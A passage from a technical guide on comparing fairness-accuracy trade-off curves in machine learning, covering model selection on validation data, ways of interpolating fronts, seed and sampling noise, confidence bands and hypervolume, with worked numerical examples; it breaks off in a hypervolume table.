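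For the same reason, the plot should show the violation each model reached, not the weight that produced it. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) follows this rule for individual fairness, which requires similar predictions for similar people. On an insurance dataset, every weight it tested gave a non-dominated model. On a survival prediction task, only one weight did when accuracy was measured by the integrated Brier score, but more than one did under the C-index, another common measure. This is one more reason to choose the error measure in advance.

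Where a gap remains because the frontier bulges upwards, a constraint on the violation is one solution. Súkeník and Lampert (2022), in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, describe another, which minimises the larger of the two weighted terms instead of their sum:

max( w L(θ), (1 − w) R(θ) )

In principle, varying w between 0 and 1 can recover the whole frontier between the loss L and the surrogate R, including its non-convex parts.

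### Equal budgets for tuning

The best learning rate or regularisation for the baseline may be a poor choice under a strong penalty, so the team should tune again at each setting. This takes a lot of compute, since ten settings, 20 configurations and five seeds make 1,000 training runs per method.

Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation error at each setting would be a mistake. Suppose that at one penalty weight a low learning rate gives an error of 0.153 and a violation of 0.150, while a higher one gives 0.162 and 0.080. Selecting by error would discard the second model, on which the penalty had more effect. Pooling can keep both, because neither dominates the other.

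However, pooling creates a different imbalance. With 20 configurations per setting, the fair method gets 200 attempts and the baseline gets 20, so giving the baseline 200 as well is safer.

A long search on noisy validation scores can end with a configuration that does worse on new data, which *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) calls overtuning. Fairness curves are probably prone to this, because measurements of the fairness violation are usually noisier than measurements of accuracy.

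Some methods avoid repeated training, for instance by giving one network the penalty weight as an input. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) cite earlier experiments in which such a network typically had to be about twice as wide to match networks trained separately for each weight. Their own method trains one model, then runs a quick search for new group thresholds at each tolerance. A method like this can produce a thousand points with very little extra computation, so a fair comparison also needs a limit on the number of models entered for each method.

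### An early template

Agarwal and colleagues set the pattern for many later comparisons when they tested their exponentiated-gradient reduction in 2018. They randomly split each of four datasets into 75% training and 25% test data.

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | Income above $50,000 | Sex |
| COMPAS | 7,918 | Reoffending | Black and white defendants |
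| Law school | 20,649 | Passing the bar exam | Black and white students |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | Prestigious occupation | Sex |

They also used Adult with four groups formed from sex and race. The underlying models were logistic regression and boosted trees, and the tolerances ranged from 0.001 to 0.1. For each dataset, they plotted test error against the violation of demographic parity and, separately, of equalized odds.

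"A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification" draws the reduction's curve from the convex envelope of its models on the training data, which is the chain of straight lines a string would form if pulled tight underneath the points. It then evaluates the models on this envelope using the test data and adds 95% confidence bands for the error. The same plot shows the unconstrained model and three other methods. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues adjusts a trained model's scores by group. The other two methods, both from Kamiran and Calders, apply only to demographic parity. Reweighting changes how much each training example counts, and relabelling changes the labels of training examples near the decision boundary.

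The reduction matched or dominated the other methods almost everywhere, within the statistical uncertainty. Relabelling often gave dominated models. Reweighting gave models on the frontier, but many still had a large violation. Post-processing reached violations statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with a higher error than the reduction at a similar violation. Errors varied much less than violations on every dataset, so most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was the Dutch census data, which had the largest relative increase in error.

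The reduction has one advantage in the main plots because it has a whole curve, while each competitor has a single point. Agarwal and colleagues partly corrected this in an appendix by adding a scaling parameter to reweighting and relabelling, which gradually moves each method back towards the unconstrained model. The reduction still matched or dominated both on test data, within the uncertainty. Their grid search, which needs less computation, sometimes missed the lowest violations in training but performed almost the same as the full algorithm on test data.

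The design has no validation set. Choosing the envelope on training data keeps the test data out of model selection, which is the most important requirement. But overfitted models look best on training data, so some of the chosen models may be poor. Súkeník and Lampert prove that this risk is specific to problems with several objectives. With enough data, every truly optimal model has a counterpart on the measured frontier that is nearly as good in both fairness and accuracy, but a model on the measured frontier can be far from every truly optimal one.

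Their proof uses labels assigned by fair coin flips. The classifiers are step functions, and the two objectives are low error and few steps. Each additional step lets a function fit the training labels a little better, so functions with many steps appear on the measured frontier. On new data every function has an error of one half, so only the functions with no steps are optimal. More training data does not remove the bad models from the frontier, but an independent validation set can be used to identify them.

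### Why test data should not choose the models

Suppose method A is a penalty method for the income example. The table shows its models after tuning, each as an (error, violation) pair.

| Penalty weight | Validation data | Kept | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | (0.149, 0.176) | Yes | (0.150, 0.180) |
| 0.5 | (0.151, 0.116) | Yes | (0.152, 0.120) |
| 1 | (0.160, 0.085) | No | (0.154, 0.090) |
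| 2 | (0.159, 0.057) | Yes | (0.160, 0.060) |
| 5 | (0.173, 0.024) | Yes | (0.175, 0.020) |

On the validation data, the model with weight 2 dominates the model with weight 1, so the team drops the model with weight 1. The dropped model does well on the test data, and a team that used the test data to choose its points would put it on the curve. Under a violation limit of 0.10, method A's lowest error would then be 0.154 instead of 0.160.

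The dropped model may be good despite an unlucky validation result, but its test result may equally have been lucky, and the team has no third dataset to check. If the team adds models with good test results and removes those with bad ones, the errors due to chance no longer cancel out, and the curve ends up too low.

The bias grows with the number of models. Suppose a method submits several models that all have a true error of 0.160 and the same violation. With 5,000 people in the test set, each measured error has a standard deviation of about 0.005. If the chance errors were independent, the lowest of five measured errors would average about 0.154, and the lowest of 50 about 0.148, which is below the baseline's 0.150 even though all 50 models have a true error of 0.160. In practice, models from one method make many of the same mistakes on the same people, so the effect is smaller but in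 the same direction. A model can also reach the frontier because its measured violation is low by chance.

Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) note in *Mind the Gap* that a method could exploit this by returning as many models as possible and using the test data to sort them. They also describe a milder form of the problem, in which a team selects models on validation data but then removes those that are dominated on test data. The remaining curve looks better than what a user would get, because a user choosing from the validation results could pick one of the removed models.

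The simplest remedy is to plot every model that passed validation, even where the resulting curve goes up and down. *FairPOT* (2025), which trades AUC against fairness, goes further and plots its full sweep, including settings that are both less accurate and less fair than the unadjusted model. The plots don't label these settings as unfit to deploy, but readers can tell from their position and so can see how much of the range is usable.

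### Optimistic and pessimistic fronts

Feurer and colleagues propose using two fronts to measure how much the removal of dominated models matters. Both start from the models that passed validation. On test data, the optimistic front keeps the models that no other model in this set dominates, and the pessimistic front keeps those that dominate no other model in the set.

Suppose method A had a fourth fair model that passed validation and then scored (0.163, 0.075) on the test data. The model at (0.160, 0.060) dominates it, so the optimistic front drops the new model and the pessimistic front drops the model at (0.160, 0.060). If the violation is limited to 0.10, the lowest error is 0.160 on the optimistic front and 0.163 on the pessimistic one. For the three fair models that method A has, the two fronts are identical because none dominates another on the test data.

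To show the effect on real data, Feurer and colleagues tuned a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on a German dataset of 1,000 credit applicants. They split the data 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets. The objectives were precision and recall instead of error and violation, but the same reasoning applies. The table gives each front's hypervolume, which is the area it dominates, so larger is better.

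| Configurations tried | Validation | Test, optimistic | Test, pessimistic | Difference on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.565 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.597 | 0.016 |
| 200 | 0.643 | 0.627 | 0.606 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.572 | 0.066 |

As the search grew from 200 to 500 configurations, the validation result and the optimistic front improved, but the pessimistic front got worse. A team that removed the dominated models would report progress from the longer search, even though some of the models it offered had become less reliable. At 500 configurations, the gap between the two fronts was about 10% of the optimistic value. The validation and test sets had only 200 people each, so noise was large, and the gap should usually be smaller on a larger dataset like Adult.

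The fronts also allow a cautious comparison of two methods, in which one wins only if its pessimistic value is above the other's optimistic value. When Feurer and colleagues compared the forest with a linear model, the linear model won after 50 configurations, the forest won after 200, and neither won after 500. By their figures, the forest also won after 100, since its pessimistic value of 0.597 is above the linear model's optimistic value of 0.580, although they write that no conclusion is possible at that point.

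### Joining the points

Now add a second method, B. Both methods submit three models, with these test results:

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | (0.152, 0.120) | (0.160, 0.060) | (0.175, 0.020) |
| Method B | (0.155, 0.100) | (0.158, 0.070) | (0.185, 0.010) |

A reader who can accept a violation of at most 0.10 needs to know the lowest error each method achieves within that limit. Method B has a model with a violation of exactly 0.10, but Method A does not, so the error on A's curve at 0.10 depends on how the team joins the points.

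**A staircase** uses only the trained models. At each budget, it shows the lowest error among the models whose violation is within that budget. At a budget of 0.10, A's model at 0.120 is too unfair, so A's error is 0.160, which is higher than B's error of 0.155.

With the violation on the horizontal axis, the line should stay flat to the right of each model and drop only at the next one. Matplotlib's default step style extends each model's error to the left instead. At a budget of 0.10, it would show A with an error of 0.152, which belongs to a model that exceeds the budget.

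**Straight lines** are justified if the decision-maker is willing to use a randomised classifier. For a budget of 0.10, A can use its first model for a randomly chosen two thirds of people and its second model for the rest:

violation = 2/3 × 0.120 + 1/3 × 0.060 = 0.100

error = 2/3 × 0.152 + 1/3 × 0.160 = 0.1547

Mixing does not help B at this budget, so its error stays at 0.1550 and A wins by a very small margin. The next table compares the two rules at other budgets. In that table, both methods can also use the baseline at (0.150, 0.180) and the classifier that always predicts "no", at (0.250, 0).

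| Violation budget | A, staircase | B, staircase | A, mixing | B, mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.152 | 0.155 | 0.1520 | 0.1538 |
| 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.155 | 0.1547 | 0.1550 |
| 0.06 | 0.160 | 0.185 | 0.1600 | 0.1625 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.185 | 0.2125 | 0.1850 |

The staircase exaggerates differences when a method has few models. At a budget of 0.06, B's error on the staircase is 0.185 because its second model exceeds the budget by 0.01. If B had one more model in that region, the large gap to A might have disappeared. A staircase therefore compares two methods fairly only if both have closely spaced models.

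Mixing depends less on the spacing, but it is an option only for someone who can accept randomised decisions. Straight lines were reasonable for Agarwal and colleagues' reduction, which returns randomised classifiers anyway. In their appendix, they also drew convex envelopes for the grid search, but someone who uses grid search to avoid randomisation can choose only the corners of that envelope.

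A straight line between two models is also accurate only for measures whose value for a mixture is the weighted average of the two models' values. Error meets this condition, and so does the gap in selection rates as long as both models favour the same group. If one model favours men by 0.06 and the other favours women by 0.06, an equal mixture has no gap, but the straight line puts it at 0.06. For ratios, the line can instead understate the violation. Suppose one model selects 40% of men and 20% of women, a ratio violation of 0.5, and another selects 10% of each, a violation of zero. An equal mixture selects 25% of men and 15% of women, so its violation is 0.4, but the straight line puts it at 0.25. F1 does not average in this way either. For such measures, the team should calculate the mixture's rates first and then the measure.

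If randomisation is acceptable, it also doesn't matter that a penalty method misses the parts of a frontier that bulge upwards, because randomly choosing between two models the method can find gives a better trade-off.

**A smooth curve** through the points has no such justification. The quadratic curve through A's three points has an error of 0.1527 at a violation of 0.10, a combination that none of A's models achieves, nor any mixture of them with each other or the baseline. The same procedure leaves B's error at 0.1550, so smoothing widens A's lead from 0.0003 to 0.0023. Splines and fitted regression lines have the same problem. A team can draw a smooth curve faintly behind the points to show a general trend, but should not read errors from it.

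Most comparisons should use the staircase as the main plot, with enough models to keep the steps small, because many decision-makers will deploy only a single fixed model. If mixing models changes the conclusion, as it does here at 0.10, the team should report both curves.

### Averaging over random seeds

Training the same method with a new random seed gives a new set of models. Averaging over seeds makes the curve more stable, but averaging all the runs with the same strength setting can distort its shape.

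Suppose one penalty weight produces A's first model with one seed and A's third model with another. The average of (0.152, 0.120) and (0.175, 0.020) is (0.1635, 0.070). On the straight lines between A's models, the error at a violation of 0.070 is only 0.1587, so the average is almost 0.005 above A's curve even though both runs are on it. This happens wherever the curve lies below the straight line between the two runs, and it makes a method look worse if its strength setting is hard to control, as in adversarial debiasing. Where the curve lies above that line, the average error is too low.

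Averaging by setting shows what to expect from training a single model at that weight. A trade-off curve instead shows the error a team can reach at a given violation after searching for a suitable setting.

Xian and colleagues therefore average results at fixed levels of violation. They run each configuration with five seeds. For each seed, they keep the models that are non-dominated on validation data, sort them by validation violation and interpolate between neighbours. They read test error and test violation at five equally spaced levels of validation violation, then average these values over the seeds.

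For example, at a level of 0.10, one seed has kept models with validation violations of 0.12 and 0.08. Their test results, written as (error, violation), are (0.153, 0.126) and (0.157, 0.088). The level is halfway between the two validation violations, so this seed contributes the midpoint of the test results, (0.155, 0.107). If a second seed contributes (0.159, 0.099), the plotted point is the average, (0.157, 0.103). Its violation differs from 0.10 because the level refers to validation data and the plot shows test data. Teams that cannot use randomised classifiers can replace the interpolation with the single model that has the lowest validation error among those whose validation violation is within the level.

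Some seeds may not reach the strictest violation levels. If only three of five seeds reach a violation of 0.01 and the team averages those three, the curve at that level describes only the successful runs. The team should either end the curve at the strictest level that every seed reaches or print the number of seeds next to each point.

A median copes better with such failures. Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, provides code for empirical attainment surfaces, which rest on a simple count. For any error e and violation v,

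α(e, v) = the share of seeds with at least one model whose error is at most e and whose violation is at most v

The median curve is the boundary of the region where α is at least one half. With five seeds, its error at each violation is the third-lowest of the five staircase errors. If four seeds have errors of 0.155, 0.157, 0.158 and 0.160 at a violation of 0.10, and the fifth has no model that fair, the median is 0.158 but the mean is undefined. The curves for one quarter and three quarters of the seeds form a band around the median that shows how much results vary between seeds.

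Watanabe's package automatically finds the non-dominated models in each run from the results the user supplies. If the user supplies test results for every trained model, the package selects models on test data, and the curve has the bias that the validation set was meant to prevent. Supplying results only for the models that passed validation removes most of this bias, but the curve is still a median of optimistic fronts.

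## How much of a gap between curves is noise

A second team that repeated an experiment exactly as described would get a somewhat different trade-off curve. Several sources of randomness contribute to the difference, and each needs to be checked separately.

| Source of noise | What changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Finite test data | Which people are in the test set | Standard errors, or resampling the test people |
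| Random seed | The order of the training data, the starting weights | Retraining on the same split |
| Data split | Who is in the training data and who is in the test data | Repeating the experiment on new splits |
| Model selection | Which models pass validation | Repeating the selection for every seed and split |

Small groups make all four worse, because each person in a small group has more influence on its rates.

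### Why the violation is noisier than the error

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 men and 500 women, and a model selects 30% of the men and 20% of the women. A rate p measured on n people has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of the two groups add up:

SE(gap) = √(0.3 × 0.7 / 1,000 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 500) = 0.023

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the measured gap of 0.100 is compatible with true gaps from 0.055 to 0.145. If two teams measure violations of 0.060 and 0.070 on separate test sets of this size, the difference of 0.010 has a standard error of about 0.033, so we can't tell from these measurements which model is fairer.

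The error is much more precise. An error of 0.150 on the same 1,500 people has a standard error of 0.009, because it is an average over everyone, while the gap is a difference between averages over two parts of the data. If individual outcomes vary about equally in both cases and one group has a share s of the people, then

SE(gap) / SE(error) ≈ 1 / √(s(1 − s))

The ratio is 2 for groups of equal size and 4.6 when one group makes up 5% of the data. Equal opportunity is even noisier. If a quarter of each group is truly positive and the true positive rates are 0.8 and 0.7, the standard error rises to 0.048.

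A rate measured on a very small group is imprecise. The test data in *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness methods for early warning systems, included 42 people of unknown gender. With 42 people, a rate near one half has a margin of error of about ±0.15. The usual normal approximation also becomes unreliable in very small groups, and *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticises earlier tests for relying on it without offering an alternative for small samples.

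### Chance inflates measured violations

A violation is an absolute value, so chance cannot push it below zero. If the true gap is zero and the standard error is 0.023, the average measured violation is

0.023 × √(2/π) = 0.018

A method whose curve stops at a violation of 0.02 on this test set may therefore have reached parity.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that many common summaries of group differences have this upward bias, and that it is largest when some groups are small. For the variance between groups, the expected excess equals the average sampling variance of the groups' rates. In the Adult dataset, where some groups defined by race and gender have fewer than 50 members, the usual summaries showed statistically significant disparities in model performance, but they were no longer significant after Lum and colleagues corrected for the bias.

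Bootstrapping adds to the bias. It draws many new samples, with replacement, from the people in the test set and recalculates the violation on each. Resampling adds more noise to the noise already in the data, so the resampled violations are even more inflated. Lum and colleagues found that the resulting intervals can miss the true value far more often than they should.

With two groups, a simple remedy is to bootstrap the signed gap (men's rate minus women's) and take absolute values only at the end. If the measured gap is 0.018 and the signed interval runs from −0.027 to 0.063, the violation could be anything from 0 to 0.063. An interval from bootstrapped absolute gaps would start at about 0.001 and wrongly exclude zero.

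### Comparing two models on the same people

Two models tested on the same people make many of the same mistakes, and a paired comparison uses this to give a narrower interval. Suppose an unmitigated baseline has an error of 0.150 on 5,000 people and a fair model has 0.160:

| | Fair model right | Fair model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 4,100 | 150 |
| Baseline wrong | 100 | 650 |

If the team treats the two errors as separate samples, the difference of 0.010 has a standard error of 0.0072 and an interval from −0.004 to 0.024. But 4,750 people do not contribute to the difference, because both models are right about them or both are wrong. The paired standard error depends almost entirely on the other 250:

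√(150 + 100 − 50² / 5,000) / 5,000 = 0.0032

The interval shrinks to between 0.004 and 0.016, so the fair model really does have a higher error.

Pairing also makes comparisons of violations more precise, though often not enough. In the example with 1,000 men and 500 women, two models with violations of 0.060 and 0.070 might favour the same group and disagree about 5% of the people in each group. Pairing would then reduce the standard error of the difference from 0.033 to 0.012, but the interval would still run from −0.014 to 0.034. With the same rate of disagreement, the team would need almost six times as many test people to distinguish a difference of 0.010 from zero.

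### Confidence intervals for the achievable frontier

Taufiq and colleagues go further and estimate an interval for the achievable frontier, the lowest violation that any model in a class can reach at each accuracy. They start by training one network that takes the penalty weight λ as an extra input, a technique called You Only Train Once (YOTO). Each training batch uses a new random λ, so the network learns to minimise L + λR for the whole range of weights. Small additional networks turn λ into a multiplier and a shift, which adjust the main network's features f:

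f′ = σ(λ) × f + μ(λ)

After training, the model produces a whole curve when given different values of λ. Training it took about as long as training one ordinary model, whereas the other in-processing methods in the comparison needed 40 models.

The next step is to use held-out data to calculate, for a given λ, a lower limit for the model's accuracy and an upper limit for its violation, each with 97.5% confidence. Suppose the model has a measured accuracy of 0.840 and a measured violation of 0.100, with margins of 0.010 and 0.023. With at least 95% confidence, its true accuracy is at least 0.830 and its true violation is at most 0.123. Since the model achieves this, the frontier at an accuracy of 0.830 is no higher than 0.123. This upper bound holds even if the model is badly trained, although it may then be far above the frontier.

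The lower bound needs an extra assumption. At the other ends of the two margins, the model has an accuracy of at most 0.850 and a violation of at least 0.077, but a better model might have a much lower violation at the same accuracy. The bound therefore has to subtract the model's unknown distance from the frontier:

τ(0.850) ≥ 0.077 − Δ, where Δ = Φ(h) − τ(acc(h))

Taufiq and colleagues estimate Δ by training a few ordinary models, usually two, at random penalty weights. If any of these models beats the YOTO curve on the held-out data, they reduce the lower bound by the largest difference. They also prove that Δ shrinks as the training data grows. However, the proof assumes a model that minimises the actual violation on the training data, while the network minimises a surrogate. Training two extra models can show that the YOTO curve is too high but cannot rule out a still better model, so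 the upper bound is much more trustworthy than the lower one.

The correction changed the lower bound for only two of twelve curves, both on Adult. Before the correction, 54% of the separately trained models for equalized odds fell below the bootstrap version of the bound. Afterwards, none did. The network's design may explain why so many fell below it. On Adult and COMPAS, the main model is a logistic regression, and λ adjusts only its final score. When the multiplier is positive, this adjustment cannot change anyone's rank, so the entire curve comes from moving one threshold that everyone shares. Separately trained models can also change the weight of each feature.

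One of their examples shows why the intervals are necessary. They drew the curve of a single YOTO model for COMPAS on two random halves of a set of 2,000 held-out people. Both curves were inside the interval, although one had clearly higher violations than the other for accuracies between 0.62 and 0.66. Without the interval, a reader might have concluded that the higher curve came from a worse method. A third curve, from a network whose training they stopped after 20 passes through the data, was above the interval, so a reader would correctly conclude that it was worse.

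They then tested other methods on tabular, image and text data. The table gives the share of each method's models above the upper bound for demographic parity, with 10% of each dataset held out.

| Method | Adult (tabular) | COMPAS (tabular) | CelebA (images) | Jigsaw (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a smoothed selection-rate gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Penalty on a sigmoid gap | 2% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
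| Penalty on a linear gap | 40% | 18% | 12% | 24% |
| Penalty on a log-sigmoid gap | 73% | 75% | 0% | 60% |
| Exponentiated-gradient reduction | 87% | 17% | not reported | not reported |
| Adversarial debiasing | 100% | 0% | 82% | 91% |
| Post-processing by randomised thresholds | 67% | 33% | 44% | 50% |

The results for COMPAS look better partly because only about 620 people were held out, compared with about 4,900 for Adult and 20,000 for CelebA. With fewer people, the intervals are wider and fewer models are flagged, so the 0% for adversarial debiasing on COMPAS is weak evidence that it works well there. The reduction's 87% on Adult is also hard to interpret, because its tolerances were spread evenly between 0 and 1, but a tolerance above about 0.12 has no effect on that dataset. Most of its runs were therefore attempts to reproduce the unmitigated baseline, and a single shortfall there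 would be counted many times.

These shares don't account for sampling error in each model's measured accuracy and fairness violation. When Taufiq and colleagues accounted for it, the overall share above the bound fell from 45% to 20% for adversarial debiasing and from 35% to 23% for the post-processing method. Sampling error could therefore explain more than half of the apparent failures of adversarial debiasing.

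They compared four ways of calculating the margins. Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities are valid for any sample size, while the normal approximation and the bootstrap are valid only for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality ignores how much the outcomes vary and gives the widest margins. For an accuracy of 0.840 on 4,900 people, its margin is 0.019, compared with 0.010 for the normal approximation. Bernstein's inequality, the normal approximation and the bootstrap gave informative intervals with as few as 1,000 held-out people, or 500 for COMPAS.

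A lender often knows the sensitive attribute for only a few applicants. In another experiment, 50 held-out people had a recorded attribute, and a model predicted it for at least 2,000 others. When the predictions were less than 90% accurate, intervals that treated them as correct often did not contain the measured curves. Taufiq and colleagues corrected this by using the 50 known cases to estimate how far the predictions distorted the measured fairness violation, and adding that uncertainty to the interval.

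The economists Liu and Molinari (2024) take a different approach in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, estimating the frontier as part of the boundary of a convex set. A regulator could use their tests to assess whether an existing algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative and whether excluding an input entirely is optimal.

### From single points to a whole curve

The 95% confidence level in Taufiq and colleagues applies to one point at a time. If a curve has ten points with independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Looking for a difference anywhere along two curves therefore requires a simultaneous band, which contains the whole curve with 95% confidence. For ten independent points, the band extends ±2.8 standard errors instead of ±1.96. Neighbouring models usually make similar mistakes,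 so the right multiplier is normally between 1.96 and 2.8.

The bootstrap can find it. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the idea to put bounds on one model's performance in many groups. In one example with synthetic data, the groups are 1,275 overlapping ranges of an input variable. They record the largest deviation over all groups in each resample, and set the width of the bounds so that they hold for every group at once. The same approach works for the difference between two trade-off curves:

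1. For each method and each violation budget, choose a model on validation data and keep that choice fixed.
2. Draw test people with replacement within each group, keeping each person's label and the predictions of all models together.
3. Recalculate the difference in error between the two methods at every budget.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times or more. The standard deviation at each budget is its standard error, and the middle 95% of the values gives the pointwise interval.
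5. In each resample, divide the deviation from the original difference by the standard error at every budget, and record the largest absolute result. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the multiplier for the simultaneous band.

Step 1 matters because a staircase curve jumps whenever a model's measured violation crosses a budget, which makes bootstrapping the staircase erratic. The team should also bootstrap the violations of the chosen models, since a model that met its budget on validation data may exceed it on test data. Dividing by the standard error in step 5 prevents the noisiest point from setting the width everywhere. Cherian and Candès also used rescaling to solve a similar problem with small groups.

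If one person contributes several records, step 2 should resample people rather than records. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, resamples whole sets of matched cases for a similar reason. A pointwise interval is enough if the team chose a single violation budget before it saw the results.

### Retraining the same model

Resampling the people in the test set doesn't capture variation from training, because the models stay fixed. In *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a study of toxic comment detection, changing only the random seed moved one large language model from among the best fairness-accuracy trade-offs to among the worst. Its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, while its equalized odds violation ranged from 0.11 to 0.30.

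Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of this variation to the order of the training data. They trained small neural networks 50 times to predict income from US census data. The violation hardly varied between runs when they changed only the starting weights, but changing only the data order made it vary about as much as changing both. Predictions were least stable for women with high incomes, the smallest combination of group and label. The violation also varied widely under three fairness methods, including a penalty for violating equalized odds.

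In the same experiments, the violation kept changing from one pass through the data to the next, long after accuracy had settled. Its distribution over passes 100 to 300 of a single run closely matched its distribution over 200 separate runs. Ganesh and colleagues therefore suggest evaluating many checkpoints of one run instead of retraining. In their setting, this takes 50 times less computation. It is a good way to spot an unstable method early, but they tested the match on networks without a fairness term, so it might not hold for methods that use a penalty or an adversary.

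A fairness method can increase the variation. In Tan and colleagues' CelebA results, the equalized odds score (out of 100) had a standard deviation of 0.6 for the unmitigated baseline and 5.8 for gap regularisation. The standard deviation of accuracy was also higher with gap regularisation, at 0.6 percentage points compared with 0.2 for the baseline.

More test data does not reduce seed noise. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model with six seeds. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the word error rate ranged over 4.7 percentage points across seeds, while the bootstrap interval for one run was 1.8 points wide. When they enlarged a separate accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds barely changed. Ordinary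 validation would not have revealed this variation, because the six models' error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on data like the training data. Training on more data, and more varied data, reduced the seed effect but did not eliminate it.

Ginjala and colleagues also suggest that a difference between two single runs counts only if it exceeds 2.77 times the standard deviation across seeds (1.96 × √2). If a classifier's violation has a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, two single runs must differ by more than 0.055. With five seeds per method, the averages must differ by about 0.025. This rule accounts only for seed noise. If all five runs use the same test set, averaging them leaves most of the sampling error in place. With a sampling error of 0.023, the average violation has a standard error of about 0.025, but error bars based only on the seeds would be 0.009.

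Repeating the experiment on new splits varies the training and test data together, but the repeats are not independent because the same people appear in many of the training sets. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) uses a common design, averaging 20 runs on random splits with 70% training and 30% test data. With this design, dividing the standard deviation by √20 makes the result look too precise. A common correction replaces the factor 1/20 in the variance with 1/20 + 30/70, which makes the standard error about three times larger.

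Even a fixed model may not always give the same decisions. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), apparently identical runs differed because Fairlearn's threshold method makes some decisions at random and its own seed was not set. A team can avoid this noise in randomised classifiers by averaging the selection probabilities instead of drawing decisions.

Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran trained models at different numerical precisions. One lower-precision setup reduced a language model's demographic parity gap from 0.057 to 0.042, below the audit's limit of 0.05. For a smaller language model and two types of tabular model, lower precision changed 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts that were already uncertain because their sampling interval contained the limit, and none of the other 43.

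### A minimum reporting standard

In a survey of recent fairness papers from major machine learning conferences, *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) found that 25 of 48 reported a fairness measure without error bars. A paper that compares trade-off curves should report at least the following:

1. The number of test people in each group and, for equal opportunity or equalized odds, the number with each true label.
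2. A 95% interval for the error and the violation of every plotted model, with the method used to calculate it. For two groups, calculate the violation's interval from the signed gap.
3. Results from at least five seeds per method, with the seed standard deviation separate from the sampling interval. Five runs give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation, so use ten or more if the conclusion depends on it.
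4. Whether the data split and the model selection were repeated, and any correction for overlapping splits.
5. A paired interval for every claimed difference between methods, at a violation budget chosen in advance. For claims about the whole curve, use a simultaneous band.
6. Each test person's group, label and predictions from every plotted model, where privacy allows. The group counts alone are not enough for a paired comparison.

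## Deciding whether one curve beats another

One curve beats another outright if, for every model on the second curve, the first has a model that is at least as accurate and at least as fair. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how large a fairness violation the decision-maker accepts, and a single score can hide this dependence.

### From single models to whole curves

Researchers in multi-objective optimisation met this problem earlier, because their algorithms also return sets of compromises. Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003) extended dominance from points to sets in *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*. Set A is better than set B if the two sets differ and, for each point in B, A contains a point that is at least as good on every axis. They also define stricter versions that require A's points to beat B's, not just match them. These rarely suit trade-off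 curves, because two in-processing methods usually share the unmitigated baseline, where neither can beat the other.

On staircase curves, method A fully dominates method B if A's error is no higher than B's at every violation budget and lower at one or more budgets. If a method cannot meet a budget, its error at that budget counts as infinite.

The running example has two methods, A and B, with three fair models each, again given as (error, violation) pairs. A's models are (0.152, 0.120), (0.160, 0.060) and (0.175, 0.020). B's are (0.155, 0.100), (0.158, 0.070) and (0.185, 0.010). A third method, C, with models at (0.151, 0.090), (0.157, 0.050) and (0.170, 0.010), would dominate both, because each of its models has lower error and no higher violation than the corresponding models of A and B.

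Dominance over a stated range is a weaker claim because it requires the same comparison only for budgets between two limits, such as 0.02 and 0.07. A lender whose policy caps the gap at 0.05 doesn't need to know which method wins at 0.15. The team should choose the limits before seeing the results, because when two curves cross, it can almost always find a range where its preferred method wins.

### Where A and B cross

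Neither A nor B dominates the other. None of the six models dominates any other, so someone with access to both methods would keep all six.

The better method changes several times as the budget tightens. The table uses the two ways of joining points described earlier. Both methods can use the baseline at (0.150, 0.180) and the constant prediction at (0.250, 0).

| Violation budget | Lower error, fixed models only | Lower error, mixing allowed |
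|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | A, by 0.003 | A, by 0.0018 |
| 0.10 | B, by 0.005 | A, by 0.0003 |
| 0.06 | A, by 0.025 | A, by 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | B, by 0.065 | B, by 0.0275 |

With fixed models, A has the lower error for budgets from 0.020 up to 0.070 and from 0.120 up to the baseline's violation of 0.180. B has the lower error from 0.010 to 0.020 and from 0.070 to 0.120. If the decision-maker accepts randomised classifiers, B has the lower error only below about 0.018 and between 0.068 and 0.090.

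### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is the most common way to reduce a curve to one number. It is the area that a method's models dominate, up to a reference point that is worse than all of them on both axes. With the reference at an error of 0.20 and a violation of 0.180, the area consists of three rectangles for each method:

| Method | Range of violations | Error | Width × height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
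| A | 0.020 to 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.040 × 0.025 | 0.00100 |
| A | 0.060 to 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.060 × 0.040 | 0.00240 |
| A | 0.120 to 0.180 | 0.152 | 0.060 × 0.048 | 0.00288 |
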